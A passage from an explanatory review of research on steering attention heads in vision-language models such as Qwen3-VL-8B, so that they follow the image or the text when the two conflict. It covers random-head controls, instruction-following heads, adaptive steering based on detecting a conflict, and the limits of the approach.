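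Removing the suppression of the rival modality also made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that raising the target modality accounts for most of the effect. At a strength of 30, however, raising the target already reduces the rival's weight in the top head to around 10⁻¹³, leaving almost nothing to suppress. The two parts could be compared properly at a strength of 1 or 2.

### Random heads can steer too

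*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) gives a reason to use more random controls. Kadir and Sonntag also worked with Qwen3-VL-8B and used the same kind of offset, but to shift attention between parts of an image. Each test image was a grid of four pictures, one of which showed the right answer. They steered 100 heads towards the right picture, then towards a wrong one. Their score was the probability of the right answer in the first case minus that in the second, so it can range from −1 to 1.

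One study tested 12 ways of selecting heads by where they attend, against 20 random sets of heads each, drawn from the same layers. None of the 12 steered significantly better than its random sets. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with a single random set can make almost any selection look good or bad. Pan and colleagues don't say how many random sets they drew.

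This doesn't refute the result of Pan and colleagues, who chose heads by patching, not by where the heads attend, and steered between image and text. Kadir and Sonntag also used an offset of 10,000 on every selected head, and a pilot suggested that some selected sets outperform random ones at lower strengths. The method of Pan and colleagues affects its weaker heads less, so it may be closer to that pilot. Repeating their ablation with a few dozen random sets would show how unusual their 30 heads are.

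Kadir and Sonntag raise a second issue, about where in the sequence the heads act. They blocked one set of heads from attending to the image and measured the effect on answers to questions about what a photo shows. Blocking the heads at every token lowered the probability of the right answer by about 13 percentage points. Blocking them only at the question and option tokens lowered it by about as much, while blocking them only at the last token had no effect. Pan and colleagues find their heads by patching the last token but apply the offset at every token, so the steering may work largely through the question tokens, which they did not patch in their search. Applying the offset only at the last token would test this.

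### Heads that carry out an instruction

Experiments in which the prompt specifies which source to follow also support targeting heads. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that move the answer towards the requested source. In conflicts where the model had followed the instruction, they switched off about 40 heads, or 5% of the total, at the instruction's tokens. When the instruction was to follow the text, this cut the rate of compliance by around 60 points. In conflicts where the model had not followed the instruction, multiplying the output of 30 heads made it comply in up to about 60% of cases. Intervening on random heads had much smaller effects.

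The researchers also checked whether switching off these heads harmed other abilities, which Pan and colleagues didn't do. With 30 heads off, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy barely changed on reading text in photos (63.10% to 63.32%) and fell slightly on general knowledge (68.3% to 66.9%). But amplifying the heads too strongly impaired the model's language. That is a reason to run the same checks on attention offsets, which could cause damage that switching heads off doesn't.

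The two studies differ on whether the same heads serve both modalities. Pan and colleagues require each head to have an effect in both directions. *Instruction Anchor* finds mostly different heads for following the image and following the text, and switching off only the few shared heads changed little. Earlier, *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* reported "router heads" that promote the answer from whichever modality the prompt requests. These findings may be compatible, because a head can respond to both kinds of patch without being essential for obeying either instruction. Comparing the lists of heads would help resolve this, since Pan and colleagues and *Instruction Anchor* both studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

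Attention offsets may also not work in every model. In *Gaze Heads*, they worked well in the Qwen, Ovis and InternVL models, but LLaVA-NeXT-7B described the chosen panel only 35.3% of the time, compared with 26.7% when random heads were steered. Pan and colleagues didn't test LLaVA-NeXT or LLaVA-1.5, the models that favour text most in MC². PaliGemma could also be difficult to steer this way, since *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* found almost no average shift in the attention of PaliGemma's important heads.

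### Steering only when the inputs disagree

Matching text raises Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MC² from 85.40% to 94.50%. Steering every input towards the image would lose part of that benefit, so Pan and colleagues also developed a version that sets the steering strength separately for each input.

The model first answers with the image alone and with the text alone. The researchers take the 50 tokens with the highest logits from each run, combine the two lists, and compare the two sets of logits by cosine similarity *s*, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A low similarity suggests a conflict. The strength is then

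$$\alpha = \alpha_{\max}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\tau - s}{\lambda}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The maximum strength is 50, the threshold τ is 0.801, and λ, which controls how sharply the strength changes, is 0.05. A similarity of 0.70 gives a strength of about 44, and a similarity of 0.90 gives about 6. Even 6 is a lot for the top head, because it makes a target token more than 100,000 times as heavy as an equally scored rival. Adaptive steering therefore mainly spares the weaker heads when the inputs seem to agree.

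AMPS, in contrast, sets the steering strength by how much the model relies on each input. Jiang and colleagues' method detects a conflict from the model's activations in a single run. Comparing the model's answers to each input alone is more direct but takes two extra runs, and head steering alone already makes answers 19% to 42% slower, depending on the model.

The researchers set the threshold using 200 pairs of matching and conflicting texts. On these pairs, the detector recognised 83.0% of the conflicts and 74.0% of the matches. With a different selection of pairs, the figures were 79% and 72%. The detector would raise many false alarms if conflicts were rare. Among 1,000 inputs with 50 conflicts, it would catch about 42 conflicts and wrongly flag about 247 matching inputs.

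A false alarm does little harm if the target modality is reliable. Pan and colleagues varied the share of conflicts from 0% to 100% and report that adaptive steering kept most of the benefit of matching text and still performed well as conflicts became more common. They show this in graphs without exact values.

### Why not just remove the other input?

If the user has already said to trust the photo, the simplest solution is to hide the caption from the model. In the MC² results above, this is more accurate than head steering for all four models. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that using one modality alone could be a strong alternative to steering.

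Keeping both inputs helps when conflicts are rare. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the accuracies above imply that the unsteered model does better with both inputs than with the image alone only if fewer than about 19% of the texts conflict with the image. Many real collections of captions probably meet that condition. But a system could also use the same detector without steering, by using both inputs when the two single-input answers agree and the target modality alone when they don't. Detection already requires the image-only run, so finishing a short answer from it would take little extra computation. If detection errors were unrelated to the model's accuracy, Qwen3-VL-8B would answer about 79% of conflicts and 92% of matching inputs correctly. Pan and colleagues don't compare adaptive steering with this alternative.

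The strongest case for steering would be a partial conflict, in which the answer needs something from each source. Suppose the photo shows a red mug, the caption says "This blue mug holds 300 ml", and the user asks for the colour and the capacity. The model can't give the capacity without the caption. Steering towards the image might correct the colour and still let the other heads carry "300 ml" to the answer, or it might suppress the capacity along with the caption's colour. None of the benchmarks contains questions like this. The matching texts in MC² don't test it either, because GPT-4.1-mini rewrote them to support the same answer as the photo.

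Someone also has to name the target modality, because the method doesn't estimate which source is right. Steering towards an outdated X-ray report therefore makes the model follow that report more reliably. The researchers also didn't reverse the order of the image and the text. Lee and colleagues found that a vector can reduce an imbalance in one order while worsening it in the other, and the same could happen with attention offsets. A non-exhaustive search in October 2026 found no replications of the method or published replies to it.
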